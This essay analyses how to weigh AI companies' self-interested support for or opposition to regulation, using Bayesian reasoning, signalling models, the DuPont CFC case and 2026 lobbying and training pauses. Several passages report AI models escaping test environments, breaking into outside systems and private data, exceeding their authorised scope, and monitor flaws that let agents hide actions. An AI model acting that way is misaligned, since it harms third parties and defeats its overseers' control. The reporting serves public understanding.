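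Rejecting a position just because it serves the speaker is also a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that their factories pollute no more than the law allows. The studies serve the industrialists' interests but may still be sound.

In *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, Goble (2026) reports that the investor Michael Burry has called the AI companies' recent warnings self-serving "hype and puffery". Goble replies that a danger can be real even if a company profits from warning about it. Likewise, Burry's own financial interest doesn't make him wrong. In 2025 he disclosed large bets against Nvidia and Palantir, whose share prices had risen with enthusiasm for AI.

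Malone (2026) lists donations, shareholdings and a marriage to argue that the AI industry is paying for the campaign to regulate it. Even if every item is accurate, the list isn't evidence about whether an AI agent could break into a hospital's network. Malone argues more usefully that the attack on Hugging Face happened in a test that rewarded cheating, and that OpenAI had switched off its safety filters. If so, the attack is weaker evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, regardless of who makes the argument.

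Motive matters when we have to take someone's word. Anyone can check a calculation, so it doesn't matter who did it. But if a company reports that its unreleased model is dangerous, outsiders usually can't check, so they have to ask how likely the company would be to report this if it were false. The philosopher Douglas Walton held that arguments about a speaker can be fair or fallacious, and that a listener can tell which by asking a few standard questions. When someone appeals to an expert, for example, the listener would ask whether that person is really an expert in the subject and was speaking in a professional capacity.

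### How much an endorsement is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far testimony should change a belief. In odds form, it is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the testimony if the claim is true / chance of the testimony if it is false)

Suppose we think there is a 30 per cent chance that a proposed safety rule is warranted. The odds are 3 to 7, or about 0.43. An independent expert then endorses the rule. She would do so with probability 0.8 if the rule were warranted and 0.2 if it weren't, so her endorsement multiplies the odds by 4, to 1.71, or a probability of 63 per cent.

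Suppose instead that the endorsement comes from a firm that would profit from the rule. The firm would endorse the rule with probability 0.9 if it were warranted and 0.75 if it weren't. The endorsement therefore raises the odds that the rule is warranted by a factor of only 1.2, to 0.51, which is a probability of 34 per cent. The firm's interest makes its endorsement much weaker evidence, but it still counts slightly in favour of the rule.

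The table adds three more cases. It assumes that every firm takes a side, and that a firm the rule would hurt opposes it with probability 0.75 if the rule is warranted and 0.9 if it isn't.

| Testimony | Chance if warranted | Chance if not | Odds multiplied by | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert endorses | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 63% |
| Firm that would profit endorses | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 34% |
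| Firm that would profit opposes | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 15% |
| Firm that would lose opposes | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 26% |
| Firm that would lose endorses | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 52% |

A company's position on a rule is much stronger evidence about the rule's merits when it goes against the company's own interest. Opposition from a company that would lose money under the rule is weak evidence, and so is support from a company that would gain.

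These probabilities are invented, and people who disagree about whether to trust Anthropic or OpenAI are mostly disagreeing about what the real ones are. Someone who thinks a firm would endorse the rule whether it was good or bad should ignore the endorsement. Someone who thinks the firm is more likely to endorse a bad rule than a good one should treat it as evidence against the rule. A company that wants to look regulated, for example, may prefer a test too weak to find anything. If it would endorse a useful test with probability 0.5 and a useless one with probability 0.8, its endorsement lowers the probability that the test is useful from 30 per cent to 21.

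Endorsements add up only if they are independent. If five independent firms each multiplied the odds that a position is sound by 1.2, they would together raise its probability from 30 per cent to 52 per cent. But Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for pacing within a day of its publication, when they had read his essay and knew how the public might react. If they would have agreed with him whatever they privately thought, their support is no further evidence that he is right.

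### What an interested adviser can convey

Companies can also tell the government how large a danger is, and those that want strict rules have a reason to exaggerate. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an adviser with such a motive can credibly convey. In their model, a well-informed sender advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. The sender can lie without penalty, and the receiver knows what the sender wants.

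Suppose the danger from AI is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The government wants the strictness of its rules to equal the danger, while a company that knows the danger wants rules 10 points stricter. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. If the government believed exact figures, the company would report a danger of 40 as 50. The government would learn to subtract 10, the company would then report 60, and soon the government could no longer infer the danger from an exact figure.

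The company can still credibly report whether the danger is above or below 30. If it reports "below", the government chooses a strictness of 15, the middle of that range, and if it reports "above", the government chooses 65. A company that knows the danger is exactly 30 wants a strictness of 40, which is 25 points from either choice. It prefers 15 if the danger is lower and 65 if it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

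The company can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. If it wanted rules only 2 points too strict, it could credibly distinguish five ranges of danger: 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64 and 64–100. The ranges are widest at the top, so its warnings of great danger are the least precise. If it wanted rules 25 points too strict, it could convey nothing.

A company that wants rules 10 points too lax has the same problem in reverse. It can credibly report only whether the danger is above or below 70, so when it says the danger is "low", the danger could be anywhere from 0 to 70.

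According to MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, and one whose interests are directly opposed can reveal nothing. AI companies fall between these extremes, because a catastrophe would hurt them too, but they wouldn't suffer all of the harm or receive all the benefits of preventing it.

These limits apply to claims that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this case with models in which the information is verifiable, so an adviser can withhold it but can't lie about it. If a company lets outsiders inspect its test results, they don't have to trust its summary, but they still have to ask which tests it left out.

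### Five tests of a company's advice

Nobody can observe a company's motives directly, so we have to look for behaviour we would expect from a sincere company but not from one that cares only about profit.

One test is whether the rule would cost the company advocating it more than it would cost competitors. If so, the company probably has some reason besides profit. This test can mislead when the company already does what the rule requires. For example, a duty to publish a safety framework would cost Anthropic little, because it has had one since 2023.

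We should also ask whether **disinterested experts agree**, meaning people who understand the subject and have little to gain or lose from the rule. Their agreement is especially useful if they reached their view before the company did. But in a young field, many experts have worked for the companies, taken grants from the same donors or hope to be hired. Experts can also agree about a danger without knowing what to do about it. A biologist who confirms that a model could help someone make a pathogen may not know whether licences or lawsuits would work better.

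If documents become public, we can compare **private lobbying with public statements**. If a company praises regulation in public but privately asks officials to weaken it, we have reason to discount the praise. The comparison can be unfair to a company that has changed its mind since the documents were written, or that objected to one bad clause in a law it otherwise supported. It can also miss self-interest, because a company may ask for the same self-serving rule in public and in private.

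A company loses nothing by supporting regulation in general, so a better test is whether it keeps that position when it has something to lose, for example when a legislature is about to pass a specific bill. Opposing the bill at that point suggests that the earlier support meant little, though the company may have good reasons to reject that particular bill. A company that never changes its position may also just be ignoring new evidence.

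Finally, we can ask whether the advocate **accepts a version of the rule that spares competitors**. A company that wants a rule for safety reasons should be willing to exempt firms that pose no danger or let them pay lower fees. Its willingness to exempt tiny firms is weak evidence of its motives, though, because they don't threaten its business. How it would treat its closest competitor is better evidence. A company can also reasonably oppose exempting a small firm that has a dangerous model.

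### DuPont and the ozone layer

Environmental policy offers a case whose outcome we know. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of world capacity. It resisted regulation for over a decade, then supported international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

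According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont expected to profit from restrictions on CFCs. After American consumers and regulators turned against CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, producers had too much capacity, and prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. But customers wouldn't pay that price while CFCs were on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. A DuPont manager later explained in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that companies in this industry earn their profits when a product is new and again when it is leaving the market.

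DuPont's patents on CFCs had expired in the 1940s, according to a timeline in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998). That doesn't fit a more cynical version of the story, in which the company backed a ban because its patents were running out.

According to another account, DuPont had secretly perfected a substitute for CFCs before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required CFC production to fall by half. Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont had patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1980. But having a way to make the chemical didn't mean DuPont had a product that worked safely in refrigerators. The historian Edward Parson told Grist (2011) that the important breakthroughs came only from early 1988 onward, and that the threat of regulation had prompted the research.

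Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, supports Parson with data on 14 substitutes. After the treaty, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent relative to patents mentioning similar industrial chemicals that had no connection to ozone, or by 135 per cent on a more cautious method. The rise was gradual and became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed.

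Parson traces the rumour of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. His description fits an article Maxwell co-wrote, although in 1997 Maxwell and Briscoe described DuPont's progress as limited. So the accusation that DuPont was using regulation against its rivals seems to have come from a rival with its own interest in the matter.

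### What the tests would have shown

Asking who bore the burden gives a mixed result for DuPont. As the largest producer, it had the most CFC sales to lose, but its laboratories gave it a better chance of replacing those sales with substitutes than small producers had, especially those in developing countries.

DuPont clearly did not maintain its support when costs rose. In the 1970s it promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also asked for a delay of two or three years and warned that 200,000 jobs depended on CFCs. When the threat of regulation faded in the early 1980s, it stopped its research on substitutes. In 1986 it accepted something like a freeze on production. When negotiators moved towards a 50 per cent cut, American producers "screamed bloody murder", in Parson's words. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont eventually supported the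 treaty, partly because it feared a stricter American law.

DuPont's private and public positions on CFCs matched fairly well by then. Two of its scientists had concluded in 1986 that production should not increase, and senior managers agreed. A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week the company decided to stop production. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already settled the commercial question two years earlier.

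DuPont was least generous towards competing technologies. In 1990 a spokesman told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon replace HCFCs, substitutes for CFCs that did less damage to ozone but still some. DuPont hoped HCFCs would meet up to 40 per cent of future demand. Meanwhile electronics companies, which had cleaned circuit boards with DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC, switched to water-based solutions or stopped cleaning the boards. Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, later asked the US Environmental Protection Agency for a "level playing field" against natural refrigerants, according to The Intercept (2018), although the makers of those refrigerants were tiny by comparison.

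Independent science justified the restrictions on CFCs. The evidence had looked weaker in 1982 and 1983, when reports cut the forecast loss of ozone to between 2 and 4 per cent. Then British scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica, and in March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty and its later amendments cut CFC production and consumption by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

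Someone who judged the treaty by DuPont's motives would have rejected a good policy. But the tests that DuPont failed did help predict that its advice would be poor on how fast to act and which substitutes to allow. Congress sensibly accepted the case for restrictions, taxed some of the extra profit that scarcity would bring, and limited HCFCs over DuPont's objections.

DuPont is one case, and people remember it because it went well. Lawmakers also had an advantage they lack with AI, because scientists could measure ozone without DuPont's permission.

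### OpenAI in Brussels

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe shows the difference between supporting regulation in general and supporting a particular law. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained records of the company's contacts with EU officials. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told the European Commission they worried that the AI Act would classify general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would impose strict transparency and human oversight duties. That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, an earlier language model, was not high-risk in itself.

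The paper opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. It also asked for exceptions for some uses in education and hiring, and for permission to make safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and placed lighter duties on general-purpose models. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights.

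Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so we can't tell how much OpenAI achieved by itself. The final law added heavier duties for the most powerful models.

OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and that the law and the technology had changed since. The dates partly support this, since OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licensing. But in May 2023, the same month as that testimony, Altman also told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act, a warning he soon withdrew.

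Altman's proposed licences were for much more powerful systems than those of 2023, whereas the European law would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling. Someone who believed that only future models were dangerous would take both positions, but so would someone who wanted to look responsible without taking on new obligations. The records show that OpenAI was trying to lighten its own burden, which justifies discounting its general statements in favour of regulation, but they don't show that it wanted rules to keep competitors out.

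### What companies said about SB 1047

California's SB 1047 gave the companies a specific bill to support or oppose. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to take "reasonable care" that it didn't cause a catastrophe, and to send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

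OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill. In a letter of 21 August 2024 to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued that California would lose talent and that AI needed a "clear federal framework" instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). There are good arguments for a national rule, but Congress was nowhere near passing one, so OpenAI gave up nothing by preferring it. In this case, its support for regulation failed the test of whether a company will back rules that burden it.

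In a July letter, Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill if they dropped a planned new state agency and barred the state from penalising developers unless a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Legislators made some of these changes. On 21 August, the same day as Kwon's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

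These letters are hard to square with the accusation that Anthropic uses safety rules to burden its rivals. A company trying to do that would have wanted the agency and early enforcement, which could have delayed challengers. Anthropic asked for a lighter law for everyone, including itself. That fits an ordinary wish to avoid regulation, or a sincere belief that officials didn't yet know enough to write detailed rules. Anthropic deserves some credit for later supporting the bill, which would have bound it and which most of the industry opposed, but by then it had already gotten some of the parts it disliked most removed.

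In June 2026, Amodei gave two reasons why Anthropic had not asked for more in those years. The policy reason was that transparency had been the right approach at the time, because detailed rules might have missed the real risks. The political reason was that such measures were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. If the political reason was the main one, Anthropic was asking for less than it thought safety required.

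Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would probably have covered xAI. That was a statement against his company's interest, but he was also suing OpenAI at the time and may have welcomed a law that constrained it.

Disinterested experts did not settle the question. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it, but she had co-founded a start-up in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also objected in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She had relevant experience and no company to protect, but she represented part of Silicon Valley.

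### OpenAI changes its position

A year after opposing SB 1047, OpenAI was still warning California about a "patchwork" of state rules. It asked Governor Newsom to align the state's rules with national and international standards, and compared state AI regulation to laws that would have hampered the Space Race (OpenAI, 2025).

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was endorsing state laws. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, calls the new strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules that Congress later turns into national law. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes this as a backup plan after the industry's push for a friendly federal law stalled. But OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois bill, which requires outside audits on top of the transparency and reporting duties in California and New York. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode,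 a critic of the company, said he was pleasantly surprised.

OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four more California bills. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not supported some of the bills before and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that the call came after some of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue.

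An attack by a company's own agents is new evidence, and so a good reason for the company to change its mind. But the attack also gave OpenAI a reason to support regulation even if it hadn't changed its mind, because opposing all rules after such an incident would have looked terrible. A sincere company and an insincere one would both have made the announcement, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI was sincere.

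Lehane wants developers to notify an organisation promptly if their models break through its security during testing and gain access to protected systems. OpenAI is one of the companies most likely to have to send such notices, and each one could bring bad publicity or a lawsuit. He also wants the national rules to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories and exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier, and he warns against using safety policy to restrict open-weight models. These exemptions are evidence against the idea that OpenAI wants to crush small firms, but they would do little to help its nearest challenger.

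Lehane lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the super PAC that campaigned against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores. Brockman need not share all of OpenAI's views, but the super PAC's advertisements gave voters in Bores's district little reason to think that OpenAI supported his law.

A company that switches sides for good reasons should keep its new position when circumstances change again. We will know more about OpenAI's reasons if Congress proposes a strict law that lets states go further, or if memories of the attack fade and a lighter bill looks possible.

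### What opponents stand to gain

Companies that oppose AI rules have equally obvious commercial interests. Investors in start-ups want their companies to launch products quickly and cheaply. Developers of open-weight models don't want to be responsible for what strangers do with them. Chip makers sell more if AI companies don't slow down, and businesses that buy AI services want lower prices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents many such businesses, urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. These interests don't make their objections wrong, but their opposition deserves as much skepticism as Anthropic's support.

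Venture capitalists and start-ups argued that SB 1047 was too strict for such a new technology and would stifle innovation. Few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would have placed no direct duties on most of them. They had a better argument about indirect effects. If Meta had stopped releasing open-weight models for fear of being sued, start-ups that built products on them would have suffered.

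One way to test the argument that safety rules hurt start-ups is to offer its supporters a bill that protects the release of open-weight models unless a model adds a serious new danger. An investor who is mainly worried about start-ups should accept the bill, or at least explain which start-ups it would still hurt. If the investor opposes every version, we should suspect that start-ups were not the main concern. But this test can mislead, since an investor may oppose every version out of a sincere belief that any new regulator will eventually expand its powers.

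Opponents of AI safety rules tend to ask for fewer rules both in private lobbying and in public statements, but that consistency is easy when the position doesn't lose them money. Their opposition would be better evidence if they stood to profit from the rule. Andreessen Horowitz may be a partial example, since it owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. If strict rules protected those two companies from competition, the firm would be opposing rules that benefit part of its portfolio. It may believe that the rules would hurt the two companies, or it may expect its many smaller investments to lose more than the two companies gained.

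Opponents of safety rules also need independent evidence for their forecasts. The claim that a law will drive developers out of California is a prediction, just like the claim that AI will help terrorists, and the people making it often profit if lawmakers believe it. Lawmakers can ask which developer would leave, what the rule would cost it and whether similar laws have driven companies away before. California has since passed SB 53, so they can now compare such forecasts with what frontier developers in the state do.

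## When AI companies accept limits on their own models

A company risks little by making a forecast or endorsing a bill, so its decisions about its own products can tell us more about what it believes. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all stopped or postponed work on their models, although no law required them to.

When an AI company limits its own model, the decision may be a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere company would find it too expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that looking responsible is worth $500 million to any AI company, and that a company that believes its model is dangerous values the extra safety at a further $1 billion. Accepting a delay that costs $300 million would not show sincerity, since either kind of company would do so for the publicity alone. At $900 million, only the company that believes in the danger would accept the delay,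 and at $2 billion neither would. Outsiders also need a way to verify the delay, because an insincere company could announce one and carry on working.

These are the main cases of 2026, in order:

| Case | What the company gave up | Likely cost | Who could check | Reversed? | Best commercial explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | General release of its strongest model | Part of a lead of several months | Anyone could see it wasn't on general sale | Yes, in June, with filters for the public | Liability for attacks, prestige |
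| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February | A contract worth up to $200 million | Possibly billions in lost sales | The Pentagon and the courts | No, Anthropic sued | Reputation with customers and staff |
| OpenAI's first pause, August | Two weeks of some training, longer for its largest run | A few weeks of progress | OpenAI | Yes, by 28 August | Liability |
| Anthropic halts tests, August | Some hacking tests and risky training environments | Small | Its testing partners, in part | The training pause lasted several weeks | Liability |
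| Meta delays Muse, cited in September | An earlier release | Unclear | Meta | Unclear | Liability, avoiding regulation |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | Training and internal use of its best models | 11 days | OpenAI | Yes, on 1 October | Liability, scarce computing power |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A release planned for October | Sales until a successor arrives | Anyone could see it wasn't on sale | A successor was expected | Customers want reliable agents |
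| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks of training | Up to six weeks of its lead | Anthropic and its staff | Due to end in January | Protecting its own property |

### OpenAI stops training twice

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause didn't delay its new flagship for long.

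The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It used at least part of the pause for safety work, setting teams of AI agents to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, and some of the agents reached the live internet.

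OpenAI said in November that this pause had a real competitive cost, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). It may have recovered some of that cost. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI short of computing power, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips that aren't training a model can often serve customers, so a pause costs a company least when it doesn't have enough chips to serve all its customers.

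Liability explains both pauses better than a chip shortage does. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If the company had kept training after the September escape and an agent had broken into a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could have shown that OpenAI knew of the danger.

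Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings in October.

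### Finished models that stayed unreleased

It's easier to check that a company has held back a product than that it has stopped training, because customers can see what is on sale. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

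Businesses won't want an agent that exceeds its instructions to handle their accounts, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. The loss from waiting may also have been modest, since thezvi was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's share prospectus. Still, a company that thought the fault minor could have shipped the model in October and repaired it later, as software companies often do. OpenAI's decision to wait is fairly good evidence that it took the fault seriously.

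Meta's case is much weaker. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security, and suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Meta had disclosed in August that Muse broke into another company during a security test, and had blamed a misconfiguration. Zuckerberg was using the delay to argue that companies can restrain themselves, so he had a reason to mention it even if it cost Meta little. To estimate that cost, an outsider would need Meta's original launch date and the test results that changed it.

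Anthropic gave up more time than either of them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei's October statement on X that the company held Mythos back from February to June and likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is nearly three times the six weeks that made headlines in November. However, selected organisations had preview access from April, so Anthropic gave up the general market during the delay but still had some customers.

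Anthropic had also delayed a model in February 2025, when its safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, and after almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg. He was about to close an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. A week's delay is a small loss, but he didn't know the tests would end that soon. If he saw a one in ten chance of a three-month delay, that alone would have added about nine days to the expected delay.

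### Tests that broke into real computers

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, describes four models that escaped their test environments and entered outside systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that a mistake during tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to become an administrator of someone else's system. It then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened a person's private data.

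Anthropic notified the people affected, suspended some of its hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments. Lawyers would probably have advised stopping the tests, and Anthropic lost few sales by doing so. Stopping them could even reduce safety, because a developer that no longer measures how well its models can hack knows less about what it is selling. Pausing the training environments was a bigger sacrifice, since they may be where models learn some of the skills that customers pay for.

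### Six weeks before the next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic wanted to guard the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. No incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

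Anthropic had told investors about the delay five weeks earlier. It disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft, and warned that such pauses could reduce its revenue. Better security keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and foreign governments, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset, so a company with no interest in public safety might have made the same choice.

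Epoch AI's figures suggest that six weeks is a long time in this market. The institute found that the lead on its capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, lasted a median of about seven weeks. Two companies might take turns at the top, each launching a better model seven weeks after the other's last one. If one launches six weeks late, its rival leads for 13 weeks instead of seven, and the late model then leads for only one week before the rival's next scheduled launch.

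That example exaggerates the damage if Anthropic can make up the time. A model needs months of further training and testing after pretraining, and some of that work may go faster if pretraining went well. Meanwhile, the company can keep improving models it has already pretrained. OpenAI had also lost about three and a half weeks of some kinds of work to its own two pauses, so Anthropic probably fell less than six weeks behind its main rival.

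By a rough estimate, the delay could cost Anthropic about $930 million in revenue. This assumes that the new model would have raised revenue by 10 per cent and that the launch slips by the full six weeks. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated market report. The company could easily afford the loss, since it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. But $930 million is a lot to pay for favourable headlines, so if the estimate is roughly right, publicity alone doesn't explain the delay.

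Reusing the computing power set aside for the run may reduce the loss. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and was struggling to keep up with demand for Claude. It could have used the freed chips to serve customers, much as OpenAI could in September.

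All this assumes that the delay is real. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company has just finished pretraining other models and is calling a normal gap between runs a pause. Another replies that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because investors can sue over false statements in it, and for that reason even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The evaluators who now work inside the company could confirm the start date if Anthropic let them publish it.

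### Fourteen days instead of sixty to ninety

Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to build better ones, much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

The difference isn't hypocrisy in itself, since a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, but it does mean that Anthropic is giving up very little for now. If each new model makes research a fifth faster than the previous one did, a 14-day wait delays progress by 2.8 days, while the waits proposed for law would delay it by 12 to 18. With four such models a year, Anthropic would lose about 11 days a year under its own rule and 48 to 72 under the law.

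Companies will give up more by limiting their own models if AI starts to do more of the research. METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it keeps to the 14 days. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and the company decides which work qualifies. A better method of finding errors in a model's reasoning, for instance, could make the model both safer and more capable. Anthropic could answer most of this criticism by having an evaluator publish which projects used the new model during the wait. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI also found the longer wait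 inadequate, calling the proposed periods "too fast" and saying nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Anthropic suffered the most visible consequences in a dispute that had little to do with training. In July 2025 it signed a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

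Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. That label, which the government normally reserves for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries, threatened Anthropic's sales to every company that does business with the military. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March and told the court it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

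Anthropic gained something from the refusal. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, and employees of rival companies signed letters of support. A company that competes for a few thousand researchers, many of whom dislike military work, may make up for a lost contract by recruiting more easily. The ban didn't ruin Anthropic, whose revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

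However, Amodei couldn't have known that when he refused. The strength of a signal depends on the harm a company expects when it decides, and here that included a long fight with the government that regulates it. The Pentagon confirmed the refusal by punishing Anthropic for it, so no audit was necessary. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was still warning investors about the Pentagon in October. A company that wanted friendly regulators to keep competitors out would be unlikely to start with such a fight.

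### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In the same week, Anthropic gave up a different commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorted models into safety levels. If a model reached a level for which Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, the company had to hold it back or weaken it until they were ready. On 24 February 2026, a new version took effect without the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

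The reason for the change is familiar: a company can't slow down alone without losing to less careful rivals. But Anthropic knew about rivals when it made the pledge. It kept the pledge while that was easy and rewrote it when competition increased, so it failed the test of holding a position as doing so gets harder. The change also affects how we should interpret the November delay. Because Anthropic had no obligation to delay, the decision is better evidence of what its leaders wanted that month, but weaker evidence of what they will do next time.

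Both companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic delays only what nobody can see and releases the products that bring in money on time. That fairly describes the autumn, but not Mythos in the spring. A developer can also believe that its current models are safe enough to sell and the next ones aren't, although every sale helps pay for the next ones.

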